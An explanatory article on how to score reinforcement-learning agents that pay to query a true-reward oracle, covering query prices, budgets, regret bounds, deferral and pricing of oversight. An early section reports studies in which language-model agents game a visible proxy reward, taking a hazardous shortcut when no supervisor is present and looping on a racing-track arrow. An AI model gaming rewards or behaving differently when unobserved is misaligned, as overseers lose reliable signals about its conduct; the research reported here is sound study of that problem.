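# How to score agents that pay to query a true-reward oracle

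## What is being scored: true reward, oracle queries and irreversible errors

Several benchmarks let an agent query an oracle when it is unsure what its designers want. The oracle is a person, an expert program or a simulator that knows the reward the designers actually care about, and the evaluator penalizes the agent for each query. Scoring such an agent requires measuring how well it did the task, how often it queried the oracle, and how often it caused irreversible damage.

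An agent can avoid most irreversible errors by asking the oracle about everything, but this takes so much of the oracle's time that the oracle might as well do the work itself. If the agent never asks, it uses none of that time but may eventually make an irreversible error. Whoever designs the score has to decide how many queries a given amount of safety justifies, and that decision can change which agent ranks first.

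### Agents, rewards and proxies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, possibly at random. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a distribution over starting states. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game or one delivery.

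*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents processes of this kind on small grids. The agent moves one cell at a time, typically losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 on reaching a goal cell. In one grid, a box blocks the direct path, and the agent can push the box but cannot pull it. If the agent pushes the box straight down, the box is stuck in a corner for good. If it takes a slightly longer route and pushes the box sideways, it can still put the box back. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, reused this grid with language-model agents and reports that the direct route earns 45 points of visible reward and the detour earns 43. Leaving the box in a corner also carries a penalty of 10 that the agent cannot see, which reduces the direct route's total to 35 and leaves the detour's at 43.

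The visible reward here is a proxy that usually, but not always, tracks what the designers want. The true reward is the quantity the evaluator cares about, which the agent may not observe unless it queries the oracle. Return is the sum of true reward over an episode or a run.

Language models do follow the proxy reward when it differs from the true reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models from 2025 on text versions of the gridworlds. One grid has a shortcut across a hazardous tile. The visible reward penalises the shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the true reward always penalises it. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the true one. The prompts left out the objective, so part of such a gap could come from not knowing the task. Çağatan and Zhao checked this on a racing circuit, where an agent can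 collect visible reward by stepping on and off a single arrow instead of driving laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its true reward from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without the instruction. Training smaller models further on the visible reward widened the gap between the two rewards.

A good return also does not show that the agent acted for good reasons. In a grid with a tile that can shut the agent down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the true reward because it mistook the tile for an item to collect and walked into it. The true reward there penalises only resistance to shutdown, so this mistake did not lower the score.

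### Where the problem came from

If optimising the proxy harder does not help, the agent needs some access to the true reward, which is hard to obtain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an office-cleaning robot. The designers want, roughly, a user who spent a few hours inspecting the office to be happy with it. Nobody can spend that long on every training episode, so the robot learns from something quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and may well sweep the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues proposed combining a limited number of calls to the true objective with frequent calls to the proxy.

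In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but is evaluated on all of them. If it were evaluated only where it saw its reward, it would have no reason to behave well elsewhere. In the random version, chance decides which rewards the agent sees. In the active version, the agent requests them, and it should use few requests and little training time. The baseline to beat is an agent that discards the unlabelled episodes and learns slowly from the rest. A better agent might use its few detailed evaluations to learn which proxies to trust. A cleaning robot, for example, might first learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection, and later that a check for visible dirt predicts that answer.

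The same paper discusses irreversible errors under a separate heading, safe exploration. An agent could check a risky action with a human before trying it. Amodei and colleagues note that there may be too many such actions, or they may come too fast for a person to judge, so the agent must judge well which ones to ask about.

Later work specified the agent's access to reward in different ways. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent has a reward function in a small set of labelled settings and must then succeed in a wider set without one, so it never decides when to see the reward. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2020), the agent makes that decision. At each step it chooses an action and whether to see the resulting reward. Each query has a fixed cost c, and the agent aims to maximise total reward minus total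 query cost. Rewards it chooses not to see still count towards the total.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) has a small example that clarifies this last rule, which is easy to misread. An agent in a row of cells can press a button that turns on reward monitoring, and it incurs a penalty for as long as monitoring stays on. The best policy is to walk to the rightmost cell with monitoring off and collect a reward that the agent never observes. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with the example of a supervisor who leaves the room, which stops the feedback but doesn't change the task.

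### What the oracle answers, and when

A query is one request to the oracle, and the answer can take several forms. Krueger and colleagues' agent receives a reward label, which gives the reward as a number. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Gallego's oracle returns a single bit per step, dangerous or not, without indicating what was wrong or how badly. An oracle can also demonstrate the task or take over. A query that hands over the decision is called a deferral. In the benchmark from *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), the agent cedes control to an expert for as many steps as it chooses and can then take it back.

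When errors are irreversible, the timing of the oracle's answer matters as much as its content. Krueger and colleagues' agent commits to an action before it sees the label, so the answer can improve later decisions but not the present one. Gallego's agents plan a whole episode in advance and read the warnings afterwards. Under deferral, by contrast, the expert's action replaces the agent's own. An evaluator who wants to know whether asking prevents catastrophes should check that answers arrive before the actions they concern, because a late label can at best prevent a repeat of the error.

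### Three quantities and two kinds of limit

The raw results of a run are its return, number of queries and number of catastrophes. A catastrophe is an error that cannot be undone within the run, or that causes a loss no later reward makes up for.

Leike and colleagues include the penalty for cornering a box in the agent's return. They note that an agent that does nothing, and so is safe, may then score below one that reaches the goal unsafely. An agent that does no harm but never reaches the goal in the 100 steps of an episode ends on −100, while one that corners the box on its way to the goal ends on 35. That ranking seems acceptable when the only harm is a cornered box. Where the error destroys equipment or injures someone, the evaluator has good reason to count it separately and state its weight, so that a reader who disagrees with the weight can substitute another. The evaluator must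 then leave the penalty out of the return to avoid counting the same damage twice. The evaluator can also leave the three quantities uncombined and report a Pareto front, the set of agents that no other agent matches on every measure and beats on at least one.

Queries can have a price or a budget. A query price, c, is the amount deducted for each query, in units of return. A query budget, B, is a hard limit on the number or total cost of queries. Under a price, the agent should ask only when it expects the answer to be worth more than c. Under a pure budget, the first B queries are free and no more are allowed, so the agent gains nothing by leaving any unused and only has to choose where to use them. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a baseline agent that asks at every timestep, which learns fast but uses up its budget immediately.

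A budget suits a team with a fixed number of reviewer hours. The evaluator also doesn't have to state how many points of task reward a minute of a reviewer's time is worth, as they would if they deducted reward for each query.

### Queries in training and queries in testing

"Number of queries" can mean different things in different studies. Christiano and colleagues counted queries during training. They used contractors' comparisons, which covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, to fit a model of the reward. The policy learned from that model's predictions and can run without further queries once training is finished.

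Danesh and colleagues counted queries only in testing. Their agent masters its training tasks without the expert, then faces unfamiliar tasks where it can query the expert, with a penalty deducted from its score when it does. Krueger and colleagues counted every query in a single run, during which the agent both learns and earns reward, and each query carries a penalty of c.

Scores that include training queries are not comparable with scores that leave them out. Suppose, as an invented example, that two agents each score 820 on the same test of 1,000 tasks, after losing 0.3 points for each test-time query. One made no queries in training and the other asked for 700 comparisons. Counting training queries at the same rate lowers the second agent's score by 210 points, to 610. The effect per task depends on how long the agent will be in use. Spread over 1,000 tasks, the deduction is 0.21 points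 a task, and over 100,000 tasks it is about 0.002. Someone paying for the whole project needs the full count, while someone staffing a help desk for an agent that already exists needs the test-time count.

The same choice applies to catastrophes. An agent may crash a thousand times in training without harm if it learns in a simulator, but not if it learns on real machinery. Return, queries and catastrophes should all be counted over the same period.

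### What an idealised oracle leaves out

Most of these set-ups assume an oracle that is correct, immediate and always the same. Kazemipour and colleagues formally assume that the monitor either reveals the true reward or hides it, and never reports a false one. Their model does allow the monitor to be unavailable. For example, a supervisor may never be available in the evening, so some rewards may stay unobservable however much the agent is willing to pay.

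The first omission is delay. Krueger and colleagues assume that the reward arrives at once, though they concede that keeping a person on call to provide it is itself costly. When the agent acts much faster than a person can respond, it can't get an instant answer at any price. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on an average comparison. This delay was tolerable in training because the questions could wait in a queue while the agent carried on.

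People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the right answer is. Gallego tested noise directly by adding false alarms to the danger signal. With false alarms on half of all harmless steps, the agents kept on average 85% of their true performance across five gridworlds. In the absent-supervisor grid, however, performance fell from 41 to 17 once the false-alarm rate reached 20%. Chance may account for some of that fall, because three noise-free runs with the same model had already ranged from 17 to 41. Gallego's noisy oracle never misses a real danger, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of error that leads to a catastrophe.

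Unlike noise, bias does not go away when more answers are averaged. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates teachers who give extra weight to the end of a clip, as a forgetful viewer might, and others who skip a question when neither clip shows much of value. Answers that depart from the ideal can occasionally help. On some tasks, Christiano and colleagues' agents did better with human answers than with the real reward, perhaps because people gave credit for progress that the real reward did not count.

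Fatigue is the least studied of these. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* reverse their answers with a fixed probability, and each of Gallego's tests has a fixed false-alarm rate, so the thousandth answer is as reliable as the first. A tired reviewer is probably less reliable. If accuracy falls as the number of questions grows, an agent that asks many questions makes its own later queries less valuable, and a constant price per query does not account for that loss.

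### Five invented agents

A small example makes the trade-offs concrete. Five agents each attempt the same 1,000 tasks. The oracle answers correctly and at once, the agents asked nothing before the run began, and all the figures are invented. The net score combines the three quantities:

Net score = return − c × (number of queries) − L × (number of catastrophes)

The catastrophe weight L is the number of points of return that the score deducts for each catastrophe. The last column of the table uses c = 0.3 and L = 50.

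| Agent | Queries | Return | Expected catastrophes | Net score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never-ask | 0 | 900 | 4 | 700 |
| Ask-100 | 100 | 950 | 2 | 820 |
| Ask-200 | 200 | 955 | 1 | 845 |
| Ask-300 | 300 | 970 | 0.5 | 855 |
| Always-ask | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 700 |

The expected number of catastrophes is an average over many repetitions of the run, so 0.5 means one catastrophe for every two runs of 1,000 tasks. For Ask-100, the sum is 950 − 0.3 × 100 − 50 × 2 = 950 − 30 − 100 = 820.

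Ask-300 scores highest with these fees and penalties. Compared with Ask-200, it adds 30 points in fees, but it earns 15 more points of return and avoids half a catastrophe, worth 25 points, for a net gain of 10. Always-ask adds another 210 points in fees and gains only 55 points over Ask-300 in exchange. Never-ask and Always-ask tie at 700, because Never-ask has a return of 900 minus 200 for catastrophes, and Always-ask has a return of 1,000 minus 300 in fees.

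## Regret that includes the price of queries

Ask-300 has the best net score of the five invented agents, 855, but that doesn't show how much better an agent could have done on the same 1,000 tasks. Regret measures that shortfall as the score of a stated reference policy, the comparator, minus the agent's own score. When queries have a price, the evaluator has to decide whether to charge the comparator for its queries too.

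### Paying to see the reward

Krueger and colleagues defined regret with query fees for the multi-armed bandit, a simple learning problem named after slot machines. The agent has K options, called arms, and picks one in each of T rounds. Each arm pays a random reward around a fixed mean that the agent doesn't know. In an ordinary bandit, the agent sees the reward of the arm it picked. In the active version, it sees that reward only if it pays c:

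Regret = expected sum over all rounds of (best mean reward − reward received + c × query made)

"Query made" is 1 in a round where the agent pays for a query and 0 otherwise. The comparator is given the best arm, so it picks that arm in every round and never pays for a query.

Suppose there are two arms with means of 0.7 and 0.5, 10,000 rounds and a query price of 2. An agent that pays to see each arm's reward ten times and then settles on the better arm has an expected regret of 42, with 40 from fees and 2 from the ten rounds on the worse arm. If it settles on the worse arm instead, it loses 0.2 in each of the remaining 9,980 rounds, which adds 1,996 to its expected regret. An agent that picks an arm at random and never pays has an expected regret of 1,000.

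Krueger and colleagues argue that the best strategy is to query for some number of rounds and then stop querying for good. A round without a query leaves the agent with the same information and fewer rounds in which to use it, so a query that wasn't worth its price before is worth even less now. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves that an agent loses nothing by following such a two-phase plan, even when some arms cost more to observe than others.

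### Why the worst case grows from T^(1/2) to T^(2/3)

How much the fee adds to regret depends on how many rewards the agent must observe to tell two arms apart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average of m observed rewards typically misses the true mean by roughly 1/√m. To distinguish two arms whose means differ by Δ, the agent needs an error smaller than Δ, which takes about 1/Δ² observations.

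In an ordinary bandit, an agent gives up only Δ in reward each time it observes the worse arm. Comparing the arms takes about 1/Δ² observations, so the agent loses about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ in total. An agent that skips the comparison loses at most ΔT over T rounds. If the agent picks whichever option loses less, its regret is about the smaller of 1/Δ and ΔT. This is largest when the two are equal, at Δ = 1/√T, where both are √T, or 100 over 10,000 rounds.

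Each of the 1/Δ² observations now costs c, no matter how close the arms are, so regret is roughly the smaller of c/Δ² and ΔT. The two are equal when Δ³ = c/T, where both are c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The table gives values for T = 10,000.

| Gap Δ | Loss from staying on the worse arm, ΔT | Fees to tell the arms apart, c = 2 | Fees to tell the arms apart, c = 50 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 100 | 20,000 | 500,000 |
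| 0.058 | 585 | 585 | 14,620 |
| 0.171 | 1,710 | 68 | 1,710 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 8 | 200 |

At c = 2, the worst gap between the arms is about 0.058, where the agent needs about 292 queries and its regret is about 585. At c = 50, the worst gap is 0.171, where the agent needs about 34 queries and its regret is about 1,710. Raising the price 25-fold makes the regret only 2.9 times as large, because the agent makes far fewer queries and accepts more mistakes. Regret is lower at smaller gaps, where the agent does better to guess, and at larger gaps, where a few queries are enough.

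The agent can reach this rate without knowing the gap by making about (T/c)^(2/3) queries and then committing to the arm that looks best. The fees come to c^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and the remaining error in its estimates, about (c/T)^(1/3) per round, adds at most about the same amount to the regret over T rounds. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, prove that no algorithm can beat this order of growth in the worst case, and they give a non-adaptive algorithm that matches it. These figures leave out constant factors, so 585 and 1,710 indicate a scale and don't predict an agent's score.

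To halve its average regret per round, an ordinary bandit agent needs four times as many rounds, while an agent that pays for queries needs eight times as many.

Partial monitoring, the general theory of learning from feedback that may not include the reward, classifies problems by these rates. When there are two possible outcomes and an adversary may choose them, there are four classes. Regret is zero in "trivial" problems and grows as T^(1/2) in "easy" ones, T^(2/3) in "hard" ones and T in "hopeless" ones, where average regret per round does not shrink to zero. The ordinary bandit is easy and the active bandit is hard. In the active bandit, each of the K arms can be treated as two actions, one with a query and one without. The actions without a query give no feedback, and each action with a query is worse by c than the same arm without one. The agent can therefore learn only by choosing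 an action it knows to be a mistake in that round.

A very low price doesn't have this effect. The term c^(1/3) × T^(2/3) exceeds √T only when c is above 1/√T, which is 0.01 for 10,000 rounds. Over that many rounds, an agent can lose around 100 points while learning which arm is best, even if feedback is free. At a price of 0.001, querying in every round adds only 10 points in fees, so a benchmark with that price barely tests whether an agent economises on queries.

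Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, study an agent that sees a description of its situation before each choice, as a recommender system sees a user's profile. The agent can pay c per arm to see feedback on any set of arms, including arms it did not pick. With K arms, T rounds and descriptions of d numbers each, worst-case regret grows as (cKd)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The factor of d^(1/3) comes from a construction in which d kinds of user arrive equally often and have nothing in common, so the agent has to solve d separate bandits with T/d rounds each.

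These T^(2/3) results assume the hardest gap between arms for the given price and run length. Baudry and colleagues also consider arms whose means differ by a fixed gap Δ. The unavoidable spending on observations then grows as (cKd/Δ²) × log T, which is far slower in T. A benchmark with widely separated arms will therefore make most querying strategies look cheap. In the table, a gap of 0.5 requires only 8 points in fees at c = 2. Evaluators should report the gaps along with the regret.

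### How an agent decides whether to ask

Two standard ways of exploring, optimism and Thompson sampling, fail here. An optimistic agent assumes that any arm it hasn't tried enough is good, and picks the arm with the highest plausible value. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of means at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true. Both methods normally lead an agent to try uncertain arms and correct its beliefs from what it sees. But a query lowers the score by c under every plausible set of means, so neither method ever gives the agent a reason to pay for one.

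Another approach is to estimate the value of the next query and pay for it if that value exceeds c. This greedy rule tends to stop too early because it ignores what several queries together could reveal. Suppose arm A has won 6 of 10 observed rounds and arm B 4 of 10. Adding one win and one loss to each record, a common way to temper small samples, gives estimates of 0.58 and 0.42. One more win would raise B only to 0.46, and one more loss would lower A only to 0.54. No single result would change the agent's choice, so the rule assigns the next query a value of zero, even though five wins in a row would put B ahead.

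An exact calculation that does look ahead is possible for arms that either win or lose, but the number of situations to consider grows as T^(2K). For six arms and 10,000 rounds that is on the order of 10^48. Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed a shortcut, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of successive queries it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. It also estimates the regret it should expect if it committed to the current best arm for all remaining rounds. It pays only if

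c × m < α × expected regret from committing now

where α is a setting that makes the agent more or less eager to ask. Once the inequality fails, the agent commits and never pays again.

In the example with arms A and B, their formula gives m = 7. Because B may be the better arm, committing to A has an expected regret of about 0.02 per round. With α = 1 and c = 2, seven queries cost 14. If 1,000 rounds remain, the expected regret of committing is about 20, so the agent queries. If 500 remain, it is about 10, so the agent stops. At c = 50, seven queries cost 350, but the expected regret of committing is only about 200 even with nearly all of 10,000 rounds left, so the agent stops at once.

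Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic on arms that win or lose, over 10,000 rounds, at prices of 2 and 50. They compared it with three other rules. The first estimates the value of several queries in a row, using a normal approximation. The second queries with probability 1/t in round t. The third stops querying when the underlying bandit algorithm has narrowed its choice to a single arm. The second and third rules ignore the price, and sometimes did badly as a result. The heuristic never quite beat the other rules, but its performance held up better across the two prices, an advantage that a benchmark with a single price would not have shown.

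In another test at c = 2, with one arm of mean 0.7, one of 0.5 and four of 0.4, the heuristic had slightly lower regret than an agent that stopped asking at a preset round. It was also much less sensitive to α than the other agent was to its stopping round. This is useful in practice, where nobody knows the right stopping round in advance.

### Queries in tasks with many steps

Bandits have no states, so the agent only chooses which arm to observe and for how long. In a Markov decision process, it also chooses which states to query. Some states are unavoidable, like the opening position in chess, and knowing their reward can't change any decision. Krueger and colleagues built a corridor that ends in a fork, where only the last two states are worth querying. Agents that estimated the value of information separately for each state did well because they skipped the unavoidable states.

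In a second environment, a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the same agents earned higher returns than their rivals but queried more often and did worse after fees. The agents that did better after fees simulated several querying plans and chose among them. When the price was 10, an agent that never queried did remarkably well, which Krueger and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic starting beliefs about reward. They warn against treating these tests as a rigorous evaluation of the algorithms, but in the chain, the agents' ranking by return differed from their ranking by regret with fees included.

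Optimism can fail when an agent has to do something before it can see any rewards. *Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of a corridor with a small coin near the agent's starting point, a large coin at the far end, and a button that lets the agent see rewards but carries a negative reward itself. An optimistic agent begins by overestimating both coins equally. The small coin looks just as good as the large one and takes fewer steps to reach, so the agent takes it without pushing the button. Since it doesn't see the reward, its estimate never changes, and it takes the small coin every time.

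Krueger and colleagues' setting is a special case of the monitored Markov decision process, in which a separate process, the monitor, controls what the agent sees. Parisi and colleagues tested several monitors. In the simplest one that penalizes queries, the agent can take an "ask" action to see the current reward, which subtracts 0.2 from its total. The large coin is worth 1 and the small ones 0.1, so the penalty equals the value of two small coins. Their own agent counts how often it has tried each combination of state and action, including "ask". Occasionally it goes to the combination it has tried least, whatever it believes about the reward there. Across 100 repetitions, it was the only one of six methods to find the best policy in the large majority of runs for every environment and monitor.

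Those results leave out most of the query costs. Parisi and colleagues paused training at intervals and scored the policy the agent would follow if it stopped exploring. The best such policy never queries, and queries made while exploring don't affect the score. The agent observed far more rewards than its rivals in the environments with monitors, and it kept querying even after the tested policy was optimal. Cumulative regret with c = 0.2 would include the cost of all those queries, so the published curves show which method learns the best policy but not which one learns it at the lowest cost.

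If no payment can reveal some rewards, regret against the true best policy may grow in proportion to T whatever the agent does. For such cases, Kazemipour and colleagues instead ask the agent to match the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward were as low as it could be. In their example, one path leads to gold and another leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, and the agent can never see which. The target policy takes the gold, so an agent that also takes it has no regret against that policy, even if the treasure was there.

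### Deferral when the outcome is free

In the problems so far, the agent pays to learn how well it did, whereas in many deferral problems it pays for advice and later learns the outcome for free. For example, a forecaster may buy a second opinion on tomorrow's temperature, but will learn the actual temperature either way.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues analyse this case in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026). In each round, the agent has its own prediction and a list of available experts with their fees. It can use its own prediction for free. Otherwise, it picks one expert, fixes a rule for correcting the expert's answer, pays the fee, and applies the rule to the answer. Correction can make a flawed expert useful. For example, a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high is worth paying for once the agent has learned to subtract the bias. After the prediction,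 the agent sees the true outcome, whether or not it paid an expert. The cost of a round is the squared prediction error plus any fee.

Their comparator knows the probabilities but not the outcome. It chooses the cheaper of two options in each round:

Comparator's cost = the smaller of (expected error of the agent's own prediction) and (expected error of the best expert after the best correction + that expert's fee)

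The comparator must choose before seeing any answer, and it pays the same fees as the agent. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm's regret against this comparator grows no faster than √T × log T.

The theorem assumes that errors and disagreements between the agent and the experts have known limits, and that buying an answer doesn't change the outcome. It also assumes that the best correction for each expert follows one fixed rule across situations, and that the expected errors are linear in features the agent can see. If the models are off by a fixed amount, the regret bound gains a term that grows roughly in proportion to T, so the agent's average regret may never approach zero.

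The earlier calculation explains why √T regret is possible here. In the active bandit, each query adds c to the regret relative to the comparator, however close the arms are. In the forecasting problem, a purchased answer improves the prediction in the same round. When it is hard to tell whether an answer is worth its fee, buying it by mistake adds only the small difference between the fee and the improvement, just as pulling a slightly worse arm adds little regret in an ordinary bandit. If the agent had to pay separately to see the outcome, paying that fee would not improve the current prediction, and the T^(2/3) argument would apply again.

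Before comparing two agents' regret, an evaluator should check which feedback each received for free. Tucker and colleagues give content moderation as a case where accurate labels are expensive. A moderation system may never get feedback on whether a post it removed broke the rules unless somebody reviews the post, so its situation is closer to the active bandit's than to the weather forecaster's.

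Growth rates alone don't settle the comparison, because they leave out constants and describe very long runs. With every constant set to 1, √T × log T is about 920 at T = 10,000, while T^(2/3) is about 460. √T × log T eventually grows more slowly, but it becomes smaller than T^(2/3) only after about 24 million rounds.

A published regret rate may also reflect the algorithm more than the difficulty of the problem. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies deferral where the agent learns only whether the action it took was correct. The paper proves an upper bound on regret of order T^(2/3), which improves to √T under an extra condition on the agent's scores. It doesn't prove that T^(2/3) is unavoidable without that condition, so a better algorithm might still reach √T.

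### Whether the comparator pays

An agent's regret depends on the comparator, as the five invented agents show. A comparator that knows every answer for free has no fees or catastrophes and earns a return of 1,000, so Ask-300, which earns 855, has a regret of 145. A comparator that needs the oracle on 150 of the 1,000 tasks, knows which ones they are, and pays 0.3 for each query earns 955, which reduces Ask-300's regret to 100.

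Switching to the second comparator lowers every agent's regret by the same 45 points, so their ranking doesn't change, but the ratios between them do. Never-ask's regret is about twice Ask-300's against the first comparator and about two and a half times against the second. A claim that one agent "halves the regret" of another therefore means little without the comparator.

The choice of comparator matters more over a long run. In the active bandit, queries only help the agent learn, and a good agent can eventually stop making them, so it makes sense to measure it against a comparator that never pays. But if 150 of every 1,000 tasks will always need the oracle, no agent can stop querying. Even an agent that makes no mistakes falls another 45 points behind that comparator with every 1,000 tasks. Its average regret never approaches zero, which an evaluator could mistake for a failure to learn.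 A comparator that pays for the queries it needs avoids this problem.

However, regret may not reflect the oracle's cost when the comparator also pays for queries. *Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022) concerns an agent that pays to inspect options before choosing one. If every inspection has the same high cost, the agent and its comparator both inspect one option per round, and the fees cancel out of the regret. The agent could then have zero regret despite paying high fees, so whoever pays them needs the total reported next to the regret.

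### One forecasting task at six prices

Montreuil and colleagues also measured how their agent's behaviour changes with the fee. They used a weather record from Jena, Germany, with twelve prediction models as experts, four of which were available in any round. The basic fee was about 0.17, in the same squared-temperature units as the prediction error, and they raised it in steps to 50 times that amount. At each fee they retuned their agent and seven competing methods on separate validation data, trying the same number of settings for each.

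The table shows their agent's results. The fourth column is the total cost minus the fees, calculated from the rounded figures they report, and the last is the lowest cost among the seven rivals.

| Fee per query | Rounds with a query | Total cost | Prediction error alone | Best rival's total cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.17 | 96% | 3.711 | 3.55 | 4.022 |
| 0.51 | 79.4% | 3.984 | 3.58 | 4.167 |
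| 0.85 | 9.7% | 4.024 | 3.94 | 4.177 |
| 1.28 | 8.15% | 4.079 | 3.97 | 4.169 |
| 2.13 | 1.85% | 4.117 | 4.08 | 4.189 |
| 8.52 | 0.1% | 4.174 | 4.17 | 4.182 |

An agent that never queries the oracle costs 4.182 on this record whatever the fee, which makes it a useful baseline. Montreuil and colleagues' agent costs less than that at all six fees, though by only 0.008 at the highest. At a fee of 0.51, six of the seven rivals cost more than never querying, because the answers they paid for didn't improve their predictions enough to cover the fee.

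When the fee rises from 0.51 to 0.85 and the agent is retuned, the total cost rises by only 0.04, but the share of rounds in which the agent queries the expert falls from 79.4% to 9.7% and its prediction error grows by about 0.36. The total cost alone doesn't show this change in behavior. Without retuning, the agent tuned for a fee of 0.51 would have a total cost of about 4.25 at a fee of 0.85, which is worse than never querying.

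The agent's lead over its seven rivals doesn't show that it is better at choosing when to ask, because it corrects the answers it buys while the rivals use them unchanged. Montreuil and colleagues ran a fairer comparison at the basic fee, in which they gave other querying rules the same correction method. One of those rules matched their agent exactly on three of four data sets, including Jena, and lost only on temperatures from Delhi, with 2.628 against the agent's 2.592. They repeated each test with different random seeds on the same stretch of weather, so the results don't show how much the costs would vary on another stretch. Because they tuned the algorithm's settings on validation data instead of using the values the theorem requires, the experiments don't test the √T × log T guarantee.

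## Setting prices for different kinds of oversight

Montreuil and colleagues charged their agent for one kind of advice. Many agents can choose among several kinds of query, which take different amounts of the oracle's time and give the agent different information. If an evaluator charges the same price c for all of them, the ranking may depend on which kind of query each agent prefers.

### What each kind of query returns

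A query can ask for a reward label, a preference or a demonstration, or it can let the oracle act for the agent (a deferral). A label may be a rating, for example from 1 to 10. A preference shows which of two trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) is better, but not by how much. The oracle's action counts towards the agent's return in a deferral but not in a demonstration.

Suppose one agent asks the oracle for 10 demonstrations that take five minutes each, and another asks for 100 comparisons that take four seconds each. The second agent makes ten times as many queries but uses less than 7 minutes of the oracle's time, while the first uses 50.

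The same oracle can also tell the agent different things about the same action. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that learn in a simulator and then make errors in the real world that they can't foresee. An oracle that watches the agent and corrects it tells the agent whether its own action was acceptable. From a demonstration, the agent learns only where the oracle acted differently, and both actions may have been fine. The agent can ask about each mismatch afterwards, but the price of the demonstration then includes those questions as well as the time it took to perform.

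### How much information an answer can carry

Information theory gives a common unit for these answers, the bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a two-way comparison carries at most 1 bit and a ten-point label at most 3.3. A demonstration of H steps, with |A| actions available to the oracle at each step, has |A|^H possible action sequences, so it carries at most H × log₂|A| bits.

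The table applies these limits to a task with 50 steps and four actions, and a reviewer who earns $30 an hour. The times are invented, though the comparison time is close to what Christiano and colleagues' contractors took.

| Query | Minutes | Money | Most bits per answer | Most bits per dollar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comparison of two clips | 0.07 | $0.03 | 1 | 30 |
| Label on a ten-point scale | 0.5 | $0.25 | 3.3 | 13 |
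| Demonstration of 50 steps | 5 | $2.50 | 100 | 40 |
| Deferral of one decision | 1 | $0.50 | 2 | 4 |

A yes-or-no answer usually carries less than one bit of information. If the agent is already 90% sure what the oracle will say, it can expect only 0.47 bits. Errors also reduce the information. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which makes them wrong 5% of the time and limits each comparison to 0.71 bits.

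A comparison is least informative when one option is obviously better. Researchers commonly assume that a person prefers option i to option j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of i − value of j)))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1 and a difference of 10 between the values, the person picks the worse option about once in 22,000 comparisons, so the agent learns almost nothing from each answer. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, avoid this waste by dropping options that are unlikely to be the best, which leaves closer and closer pairs to compare. They prove that finding a nearly optimal option then takes the same order of comparisons as it would take numerical scores. The proof assumes that answers follow the formula above and that values vary smoothly across options, and it ignores constant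 factors. Even so, it gives an evaluator a reason not to charge 3.3 times as much for a ten-point label merely because it can carry 3.3 times as many bits.

An agent can also save reviewers' time by choosing its comparisons in batches. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) let the agent collect many pairs of trajectories, pick the pairs that would be most informative about the reward, and send them to reviewers together. They report results competitive with learning from the reward itself, using a small number of comparisons. However, their definition of regret has no query fee, so it doesn't measure the value of the time saved.

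### Why bits make a poor price

Most of the bits in an answer may not affect what the agent does next. Suppose an agent only needs to know whether to take the left or the right corridor. A 50-step demonstration can carry 100 bits, but 99 of them may describe how the oracle walks down the corridor. A single comparison of the two corridors could settle the choice for three cents.

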